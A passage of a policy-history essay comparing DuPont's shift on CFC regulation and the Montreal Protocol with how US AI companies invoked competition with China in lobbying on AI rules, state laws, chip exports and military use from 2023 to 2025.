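Falkner is more sceptical about the profits. He thinks the producers never found a solution in which everyone won, and that the treaty was a second-best outcome for firms that had fought regulation for over ten years. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the treaty with different alternatives. DuPont probably did worse than it would have with no limits on CFCs, but a treaty and a new line of specialty chemicals looked good compared with strict American rules that left European producers alone, which its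 managers thought they were facing in 1986.

### Rules, rivals and credit

The best evidence that fear of regulation drove DuPont's research comes from 1980 and 1981. DuPont had spent some $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. For a few months at the end of the Carter administration, the EPA threatened to regulate all uses of CFCs. DuPont and its competitors dropped their research within about a year after that threat faded. The National Academy of Sciences did not publish its lower estimates of ozone loss until 1982, so DuPont seems to have stopped looking for substitutes while the official forecast was still at its most alarming. DuPont's scientists may have heard early that the forecast was coming down, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The company resumed the research in 1986, when the EPA was under a court deadline and before there was a treaty.

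Fear of American regulation explains the March 1988 decision less directly. The EPA had just proposed rules that went no further than the treaty, so the threat of strict domestic rules was weaker than at any time in the previous two years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont officials saw that the panel's findings would soon speed up regulation. If so, the science influenced DuPont partly by changing what the company expected governments to do.

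DuPont wanted a treaty so that it could compete with European producers on equal terms, but that can't be why it promised to stop making CFCs before ICI or Atochem had made a similar promise. The treaty did lower the risk of going first, because it limited each country's consumption, including imports. European producers therefore could not simply ship CFCs to the American customers that DuPont was leaving. DuPont had also given itself until about the end of the century to stop production.

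Another possible reason is that DuPont wanted public credit. Malloy, its vice-president for external affairs, argued to colleagues that if DuPont did not act, other producers would announce their own withdrawal, and that the market leader should get most of the public praise. This explains well why DuPont announced the decision within days, loudly and alone. It doesn't explain the decision itself, because the argument works only if everyone already expects CFCs to end. Mike Harris of ICI said at the time that fully halogenated CFCs were clearly going to disappear eventually. Lee Thomas of the EPA praised the announcement as an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be available soon, and DuPont went on to use CFCs as its main example of corporate environmentalism.

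### Were the substitutes ready?

All five explanations depend to some degree on what DuPont had in its laboratories. The best-known one is that DuPont already had a substitute for CFCs. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that this technology made political action possible. DuPont identified HFC-134a, which would replace CFCs in most refrigerators and cars, in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of the Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there", presumably measuring the market by weight, as American chemical firms did.

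Ted Parson, a legal scholar who wrote *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of ozone policy, told Grist that this is one of half a dozen things everyone knows about the ozone case that are wrong. He doesn't deny that the molecules were known. CFC-12, the standard refrigerant, is a carbon atom carrying two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. When CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen such candidates, and laboratories at DuPont, ICI, Allied and Atochem soon confirmed that they could make them.

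In 1979 DuPont reported, in Parson's paraphrase, that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle, but that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much, and would each take ten years of research to develop. It then stopped working on them. When the EPA invited it to a workshop in mid-1986, DuPont had learned nothing new and gave the same assessment. People had taken it in 1979 to mean that substitutes were a distant hope, but in 1986, with some help from environmental groups and EPA officials, they took it to mean that a few years' work and a higher price would probably be enough.

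Parson says that the technical advances that made the substitutes usable began in early 1988, after governments had agreed on the 50% cut, and that firms pursued them because of the threat of the cut. Firms solved many separate problems, each for a particular chemical in a particular use, rather than making a single breakthrough. By his account, DuPont had made no major breakthrough by March 1988 and "reacted in panic" to the Ozone Trends Panel.

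Parson traces the other story to executives at ICI, who told two researchers in interviews that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and that the Americans had pushed the treaty through to exploit it. He says the researchers repeated this uncritically in a 1993 article in the journal *International Environmental Affairs*. He doesn't name them, but the description matches an article on the British response by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. Maxwell is also the first author of the 1997 paper that makes the profit case. That paper is more careful. It reports the breakthrough as something European producers feared and describes DuPont's own progress on substitutes as limited.

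ICI's suspicion seems odd given its own patents. Darragh (1982), an ICI patent on a new route to HFC-134a, was first filed in Britain in May 1977, three years before the DuPont patent in the Dialogue Earth article. Both firms had worked on HFC-134a, but neither was selling it, and DuPont was still working out how to make it well. Manzer (1992), in *Gas-Phase Fluorination Process*, covers an "improved process" that DuPont first filed in the United States on 24 February 1988, a month before the phase-out announcement. *Manufacture of 1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane* (European Patent Office, 1995), which began as a DuPont application in February 1989, describes making the chemical in a single reaction step.

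A larger count of patents points the same way. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted the American patents that mentioned each of 14 candidate substitutes, by application year, and used industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone as a comparison group. Before 1987 the average substitute appeared in about five patents a year, and the trend was flat. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of nearly 400%. A second method, which treats the 14 chemicals as one group because many patents mention several of them, gives a smaller increase of 135%. Patents on HFC-134a rose from roughly one a year to about 30.

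Dugoua used the same data to test the idea of a secret breakthrough. If firms had been holding back finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them before competitors did once the treaty was signed, and applications would have jumped in the following months. Instead, applications rose gradually, at DuPont as at other firms. However, DuPont and Allied each filed patents in the weeks after Montreal that other inventors later cited heavily, so the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies.

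The patent count is strong evidence against a hidden stock of inventions, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone produced the new ones. The rise in patents becomes statistically clear only in 1989, after the panel had reported and DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs. Either event could have prompted other companies to do more research.

DuPont's research budget complicates Parson's account a little. The company committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest programme in the industry. In the late 1970s it had spent $70 million, or about $14 million a year, but consumer prices roughly doubled between 1977 and 1989. In real terms, the 1988 budget was hardly higher than the old one, and the 1989 budget was about one and a half times as large. DuPont's early research was a serious effort, and it must have taught the company a good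 deal about which molecules to pursue.

Much of the disagreement is about what "available" means. Substitutes were available by the late 1970s in the sense that chemists at DuPont and its rivals knew which molecules to try, but in March 1988 there were almost no tested products that a refrigerator maker or other manufacturer could order for the main uses. A substitute that costs several times as much as a CFC also isn't commercially available while the CFC is legal, even if it works well, so the law helped make substitutes available. Dialogue Earth quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the issue a chicken-and-egg situation, in which "without regulation there could be no substitutes", while many people thought that there could be no regulation without the promise of them. In 1986 that promise existed, although most of the substitutes did not, and Maxwell and Briscoe think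 that it strengthened the case for a phase-out.

### Defending the replacements

Once the producers expected CFC production to end, they cooperated on research that none of them could sell. In late 1987 and early 1988, before DuPont's announcement, 13 companies from around the world set up two joint programmes, one to test the toxicity of the candidate chemicals and the other to find out what they would do in the environment. Every company needed the same data on the same chemicals, and the animal tests took years. Regulators were also more likely to accept one set of results from respected laboratories than a dozen sets from companies with a stake in the outcome.

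Chemical producers competed to manufacture HFC-134a. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial quantities before 1993. A year later DuPont said that it would start production by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. Carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt the chemical as soon as they could get it, although regulators had not finished approving it. Andersen and colleagues say that this commitment gave producers the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it.

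Environmental groups wanted to restrict HCFCs too, because they contain chlorine. DuPont and the French producer, by then called Elf Atochem, expanded their HCFC production while also developing HFCs. ICI added no HCFC capacity and pushed its customers towards HFCs. In January 1990 Bedsole told Congress to be "sceptical about claims that technologies other than HCFCs are viable in the near term". DuPont argued that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment, so users would keep their CFCs for longer and more chlorine would reach the ozone layer.

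DuPont's argument had some merit. HCFC-123, one of the HCFCs that DuPont was defending, does less than 2% as much harm to ozone as CFC-12, so replacing CFC-12 with it was a large gain even if HCFC-123 stayed in use for decades. But the argument also protected plants that DuPont was building. The company supported ending CFCs, which it was already leaving, while resisting limits on the HCFCs it was moving into. Congress was not persuaded, and its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC. By 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the more harmful HCFCs.

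Governments also switched positions. In the mid-1980s the United States had wanted a strict treaty and most European governments a loose one. By the early 1990s the Europeans, except France, were pressing for an early end to HCFCs, while American negotiators held out for later dates. In Copenhagen in 1992 the Americans won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioning of large buildings until 2030. Falkner attributes the reversal to the companies' different choices of product.

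DuPont also changed its mind about how quickly to phase out CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that moving the phaseout up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. In 1991 its executives took new findings from research flights over the Arctic to the head of the EPA and encouraged him to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had warned about.

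The Arctic data were alarming and may be a sufficient explanation. But DuPont's interests had shifted in the same direction. By 1991 it had invested in factories to make CFC replacements, and customers could put off buying those for as long as cheap CFCs were on sale. The available evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

DuPont had helped bring about the legal cap on CFCs, but it did not receive all the expected gains. A cap makes CFCs scarce, which raises their price without raising the cost of production, so a producer can profit even if it has no substitute to sell. Environmental groups saw this and persuaded Congress to tax the windfall.

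The electronics industry did more damage to DuPont's plans. It cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. At first the manufacturers said they could not do without it, and the US military's specifications required CFC solvents. DuPont hoped to sell them a direct replacement. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards just as well with a water-based process, and other firms redesigned their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that his company preferred to move at its own pace. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, and DuPont did not replace most of its lost sales with sales of other products.

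European makers of spray cans also turned down the HCFC-22 that the chemical companies offered them, and within two years of the treaty they had switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper. In Germany, Greenpeace found a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer willing to build refrigerators cooled with hydrocarbons, and by 1996 these refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. They did not catch on in North America, partly because of safety rules and partly because American manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

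By 2017, only about 15% of the uses that once depended on ozone-destroying chemicals had switched to fluorinated replacements like DuPont's, according to Andersen and colleagues. The rest had moved to other technologies, tighter recycling, or doing without. That 15% is a worldwide share of uses, counted decades later, so it doesn't convert directly into sales. If we use it in the revenue formula anyway, revenue at 5 to 10 times the old price is 0.75 to 1.5 times what it was, well short of the doubling or quadrupling that the 1980s projections implied.

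### Who set the pace

Each of these choices by a chemical company or its customers changed what governments believed they could ask for. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so when revising the treaty they had to rely on companies to tell them how fast the world could phase out CFCs. Industry experts sat on the technical panels that advised the negotiators. In 1989 a panel reported that the world could cut the main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Two years later its successor thought that almost all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997.

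At the 1990 treaty talks in London, the European Community wanted to end CFCs by 1997, under pressure from Germany, where Hoechst had already promised to stop by 1995. The United States wanted 2000, which was DuPont's date, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible. The negotiators settled on 2000. DuPont then changed its view, as did Washington, and at Copenhagen the treaty's members moved the date to the start of 1996 with little argument.

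Falkner goes further, arguing that company decisions did more than any scientific or political development to make a total phase-out thinkable. That seems too strong, since new bad news about the ozone layer came before each of DuPont's moves, in 1988 and 1991. Dugoua's account seems better. In it, a modest but binding treaty made companies do research, which made deeper cuts cheaper, and governments then agreed to those cuts. The 1987 treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so firms could believe it would last.

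The largest producers also kept an advantage over the smallest. Developing countries wanted the right to the new technology. In London they got a fund to help pay for the change and a promise of easier access, but not compulsory licensing. DuPont had asked for a common limit so that foreign rivals could not undercut it, and the resulting limit was hardest on small producers who couldn't make the replacements.

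DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, well ahead of the legal deadline and its own original target. But American carmakers were only beginning that year to fit air conditioners designed for HFC-134a, and they pointed out that 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for repairs. The US government, worried about angry motorists, asked DuPont to continue production for another year. DuPont's warning of severe economic and social disruption therefore had some basis, though a shortage of coolant for old cars would have been much less serious than that. Production for ordinary use in the United States ended at the start of 1996.

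### What came first

| Condition | September 1986: DuPont backs a worldwide cap | March 1988: DuPont promises to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate replacement molecules | Known since the 1970s | Known |
| Threat of stricter American rules | Strong | Weaker, but likely to revive |
| Limits on European producers | Weak: a European cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in spray-can use | Treaty cuts agreed, not yet in force |
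| Measured ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | None published | Reported nine days earlier |
| Main refrigerant replacement through its safety tests | No | No |
| Main refrigerant replacement in commercial production | No | No |
| Large customers committed to switching | No | Very few |

The last three rows show that DuPont moved both times without a finished product for its main market, which rules out the simple version of the common story. DuPont may still have moved because it expected to have one. It had a list of candidate molecules, ten years' knowledge of their faults, and more money for research than any competitor. A producer with none of these might have read the same report in March 1988 and kept quiet.

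The other rows are harder to rank, because the threat of regulation and the scientific alarm usually rose together. Around 1981, however, the threat went away before the official forecast improved, and DuPont stopped its research. In March 1988 the scientific news came first, while the EPA was still asking for nothing beyond the treaty, and DuPont went further than the law required. Most likely, DuPont got ready to leave CFCs because it expected binding rules, and the measurements determined when it left.

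## How AI companies came to argue from competition with China, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from DuPont, which resisted limits on CFCs for 12 years and then asked for a worldwide limit. OpenAI asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, six months after it released ChatGPT, but by March 2025 it was asking the White House for relief from regulation. It cited China in 2023 as a reason to write the rules carefully, and in 2025 as its main reason for keeping them voluntary.

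### Witnesses who asked for rules, 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models grew more powerful. He suggested licences and tests for models above a set level of capability (Hendrix 2023, in *Transcript*). When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

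Altman supported creating a new agency, but Welch asked him what could go wrong with one. Altman's first worry was that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also feared that it would burden small companies and open-source developers with costs that only a firm like OpenAI could afford, so he wanted the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside him, added the risk of regulatory capture.

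Some senators took the argument further than he did. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, rejected a six-month halt to the largest training projects because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead". Marcus, who had signed the open letter proposing the halt, replied that the country did have to keep pace with foreign rivals in research, but that this did not settle how widely a company should release a product. He said a firm could offer a new model to a million or ten million people and find the problems before releasing it to a hundred million.

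This is a good objection, and the later debate mostly did not address it. A rival may well gain power at American companies' expense if they stop training better models, but it's hard to see what the Chinese state gains if they delay a consumer product for outside review and lose sales.

Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) anticipated being asked why anyone should build AI if it is so dangerous. Part of his answer was that giving it up would "hand over its power, risks, and moral dilemmas to adversaries", though the written testimony doesn't name China. Most of the national security threats he described came from AI itself. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models could fill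 in some of the difficult steps, though not reliably, and Amodei expected them to fill in all the missing steps within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

Amodei wanted the government to make every new model pass safety tests before release. He warned that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", but thought the slowdown might be necessary. To make it acceptable, he proposed tighter control of the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the models stored on companies' servers, which would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

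His own figures explain why he put chips first. He estimated a model's power roughly as a product of three things, each of them growing:

yearly growth = number of chips (2 to 5 times) × speed of each chip (1.4 to 2 times) × better algorithms (2 times)

That comes to between 6 and 20 times a year. A country that could buy no new chips would have only the last factor, a doubling each year. The calculation overstates what controls can do, because it assumes that nobody smuggles chips and that researchers can improve algorithms without many chips for experiments. But it shows how Amodei could use the foreign-competitor argument to support a limit at home, since American companies could slow down too without falling behind if the government slowed the rival.

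Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI start-ups, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Extracts on buchman.co.il include his claim that the "single greatest risk" of AI was that China would come to dominate it. His reason was that the Chinese Communist Party meant to spread its own AI abroad along with its telephone networks, loans and apps. Fortune (2023) quoted his closing line, "We win, they lose". Andreessen wanted American companies to build AI as fast as they could, and regarded licensing as a way for big firms to shut out small ones.

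In July 2023 Marc Andreessen said that his conversations with Washington policymakers "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). He was reporting, in effect, that policymakers had accepted the securitizing move. Any company with business before Congress would also have learned from the remark which argument to use.

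### "Democratic AI" and a California bill, 2024

Altman made the argument more forcefully the following summer. On 25 July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option." *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma 2024) quotes the passage at length.

Axios (2024) listed Altman's four requests. He wanted government and industry to protect models and data from theft, and to build far more data centres and power plants. He also wanted clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and international institutions for AI, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The list did not include the licence he had proposed to the Senate.

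The IAEA model fits poorly with the rest of Altman's article, because China and Russia are both IAEA members. A coalition against authoritarian states could not apply one limit to every country, as an agency like the IAEA could, because it would leave out China, and the complaint is that China is free of limits. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make safety compulsory. Its *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) welcomed the parts on cybersecurity and export controls but said that the article "falls short" on the rest.

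Meanwhile, California was close to passing a compulsory rule. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and pay for outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued them if they caused a catastrophe. The bill was meant to reduce the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Brice (2024) in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*.

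On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill. OpenAI's letter, by its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, opposed it (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon wrote that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that states would compete with those agencies for the few people who understood them. He added that a federal framework would help keep the American advantage over "countries like China", and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California.

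Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It agreed with OpenAI that these were national security questions and that "in theory" the federal government might handle them best. But it expected the dangers to arrive in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

The two companies shared the premise but disagreed about what to expect from Congress. So far Anthropic has been right, since Congress had passed no law of this kind by the end of 2025. OpenAI's letter endorsed three federal bills, which would have backed a government testing institute, shared computing power with researchers and paid for AI education. None would have required a developer to do anything before releasing a model. President Biden's executive order on AI went a little further, but President Trump revoked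 it in January 2025.

Anthropic gave its support after legislators adopted many of the amendments it had requested. These removed a proposed state regulator for frontier models and limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to write detailed rules, so the law should let companies write their own plans and hold them responsible if those plans failed. The amended bill would still have been stronger than no law, which was the outcome in California, though a critic could call it a weak law written by a company it would have regulated.

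Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly fair, because Kwon objected to which government would enforce the safety plans but said almost nothing about what the plans should contain. Wiener also pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving out of the state would not have helped. Google and Meta also wrote to him with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

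The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated reason, which had little to do with China, was that the bill singled out the most expensive models and ignored how people used them, so it might give the public a false sense of security.

### What DeepSeek's R1 proved, and to whom

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind. DeepSeek let anyone download it and said the final training run of the model R1 was built on had cost less than $6 million. A week later, the market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, fell by nearly $600 billion in one day.

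Many people took this as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia weakened to meet the American rules of the time, and it seemed to have made up the difference with better algorithms, the one factor in Amodei's formula that controls can't restrict. Amodei disagreed in an essay that month, writing that DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the existing trend in algorithms, and that a company this good with few chips would be more dangerous with many, so the controls mattered more than before.

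Others drew different lessons from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the world would settle on one open-source standard and that it should be American. This suited Meta, which gave its own models away, but he had said much the same in July 2024. In *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, also blamed closed models. He wrote that while the Biden administration favoured secrecy, Chinese developers had "quietly captured the open-source heartbeat of global AI".

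In its March proposals to the White House, OpenAI conceded that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but called it an important gauge of the race. It warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and said that DeepSeek's models more readily gave instructions for crimes such as identity fraud. When Anthropic (2025) tested R1, the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even from users who made their malicious purpose plain. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a real danger, but said the government needed to be able to check the next such model quickly.

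DeepSeek's R1 was a surprise, and it made competition with China the usual context for American AI policy. It was close to useless as evidence for any particular policy, because nearly everyone responded by asking for what they had already wanted. OpenAI was a partial exception. After R1, Altman said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and it released one in August 2025.

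### The submissions to the White House

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments by the March deadline, according to Mintz (2025). *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared what the biggest companies wanted.

Much of the disagreement was about the "AI diffusion" rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips without limit, most other countries could buy a capped number, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none.

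| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Override them for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Override them | No request in Meyer's comparison |
| Copyright | Keep fair use for training | Keep fair use and exceptions for data mining | No request in Meyer's comparison |
| Chip exports | Move more countries into the top tier; keep China out | Ease a rule that burdens American cloud companies | Restrict more chips; allow fewer unlicensed orders |
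| Testing for security risks | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Shared technical standards | Government testing now; a legal duty if the evidence calls for it |

Under OpenAI's voluntary scheme, companies would let federal agencies test their models in return for the legal protection. Meyer noted that most of the top companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. The government would have been granting legal protection for testing it had previously received without giving anything in return.

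OpenAI reasonably argued that state laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones, but the 781 state bills it cited covered AI of every sort. Seven months earlier, Kwon had told Wiener that states should keep legislating on deepfakes and bias in hiring. Far fewer of the bills concerned the security of advanced models. OpenAI's only example of a bill on that subject was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

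On copyright, OpenAI wanted the government to preserve fair use, stop other countries from imposing their laws on American AI firms, and open up more of its own data. On energy, it suggested a "national security waiver" from environmental review for AI power projects, and wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to put data centres ahead of other buyers of gas turbines. The energy proposals come closer to securitization in the strict sense, because OpenAI was invoking a threat to the country to justify skipping an ordinary procedure.

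Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was milder in tone but had many of the same aims. Google wrote of "a global AI competition" and said that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". In the pages on American law, it named China only in a passage about patents. Meyer reports that Google could accept federal regulation of particular uses of AI if developers were not responsible when other people misused their models. Google also wanted an international norm that only a company's home government could examine its models in depth.

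Google, a cloud provider, supported the aims of the diffusion rule but said it placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Microsoft is also a cloud provider, and its president, Brad Smith, argued publicly for more countries in the top tier and for stricter enforcement against small data-centre firms in Asia and the Middle East that might be renting chips to Chinese customers. Meta did not publicise its submission.

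Anthropic wanted the rule tightened because it thought smugglers would exploit a provision that let a buyer in a middle-tier country order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. It also wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China within the limits of the American rules. The H20 is weaker for training a model from scratch but good at generating text, and developers now improve their models partly by having them generate large numbers of answers and learn from them.

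Of the four demands, the one for no limit is closest to the requests to override state laws. Anthropic's chip controls were aimed at China, but the legal duty to test that it wanted would have limited American companies, including Anthropic, whatever China did. OpenAI's export policy was aimed both at China and at winning new customers. In its document, OpenAI describes the world outside China and China's few allies as a "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales plans. Meyer's comparison does not include an offer to accept a limit once China accepted one.

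The argument from competition with China can support subsidies as easily as exemptions. The companies also used it to make requests that had nothing to do with limits and so fall outside the four demands. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and OpenAI wanted tax credits and loans for data centres. In October OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office that American leadership depended on "chips, data, talent and energy".

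Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) summed up OpenAI's approach as looser rules at home and tighter ones on China. Every submission is easy to read as self-interested. The cloud companies opposed limits on selling computing power abroad. The model developers that wanted chip controls did not make chips. Anthropic's plan would have cost Nvidia far more than Anthropic and held back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

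I don't think that settles the matter for Anthropic, because it had been asking for much the same combination since July 2023, before it had a serious Chinese competitor. OpenAI's position is harder to defend. It had opposed state rules on frontier models since 2024 and had always preferred federal ones, but the federal rule it preferred had changed too, from a licence to a voluntary scheme, and the release of R1 doesn't explain that change. A Chinese model that gives criminals more help is a reason to test models, and Washington could have tested both R1 and American models.

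### The ban on state laws

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about winning the AI race against China. Fortune (2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential" and reported his message that American AI must not be "slowed down" by badly designed rules. He told them that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead, though two years earlier he had suggested requiring a licence to release models.

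The same month, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Andreessen's firm also backed it.

Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long because AI might change the world in two, and that Congress was proposing to stop the states from regulating AI without putting anything in place of their laws. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test their models for serious dangers. He was also worried about China, and in the same article he supported export controls on chips.

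The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The argument about competition with China was still persuasive, but many Republicans cared more about other arguments. Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared for her state's law against copying musicians' voices and for laws protecting children online. The ban was so broad that its supporters had to defend overriding all of these to stop a few laws about advanced models.

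When the White House published its Action Plan later that month, Anthropic praised the plan's support for energy projects and safety testing, and said that strict export controls and transparency standards remained "crucial next steps". It still opposed barring states from regulating AI while Congress did nothing. In September it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's replacement for SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that month.

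Anthropic had no more success on chip controls than the other companies had had on state laws. The administration restricted the H20 in April, as Anthropic had asked, but withdrew the diffusion rule in May and let Nvidia resume H20 sales that summer. Like Anthropic, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued from competition with China, but he opposed the controls. He said they were pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei and losing America its place as the world's supplier. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

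### Money and the executive order

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group said it would support politicians of both parties who favoured a single national framework for AI and oppose those who wanted a patchwork of state rules. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI did not donate.

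In November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring safety plans from the largest AI developers. The fund's leaders said that laws like his would make it possible for China to win the AI race.

Companies also spent more on ordinary lobbying, although far less than that. Federal law requires them to report this spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and a little over $3 million for the same years. Both companies' spending rose about elevenfold in two years. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported more than $24 million for 2024.

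These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so they don't show how much anyone spent on arguments about China. They also exclude lobbying in state capitals and spending through trade associations and political funds. By these totals, Anthropic, which is often cast as the company asking for rules, spent as much on lobbying as OpenAI.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) predicted in March that preemption would become the most important AI policy debate of the year, and called it "fundamentally a debate about national security, economic dominance, and federalism". In November, Trump called for one federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in early December after members of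 both parties objected.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would not override state child safety rules.

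The order did not cancel any state law, because a president can't do that by decree. OpenAI had written in a footnote to its March proposals that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

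## Defence contracts and the limits companies set on them, 2024 to 2026

While AI companies were asking the US government for relief from rules, they were also starting to sell to the US military. At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still banned military uses of their models, and Google still promised not to build weapons. By February 2025, OpenAI and Google had deleted those commitments, and Meta had exempted the United States and its allies from its ban.

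### From bans to contracts

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024. The old version had forbidden "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one still prohibited developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That was a fair point, since the old wording, taken literally, would have stopped an army hospital from drafting a letter with ChatGPT. But the new policy also no longer clearly ruled out a lot of military work that is more consequential than paperwork but isn't weapons use, such as sorting intelligence or planning an operation.

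Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, also forbade military use. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model anyway. Three days later Meta said that American defence agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use the models. It repeated Zuckerberg's usual argument that the world's open standard should be American. The foreign-competitor argument fits this case unusually well, because Meta could not enforce the ban once anyone could download the model, so the ban restrained law-abiding American users but not the Chinese researchers.

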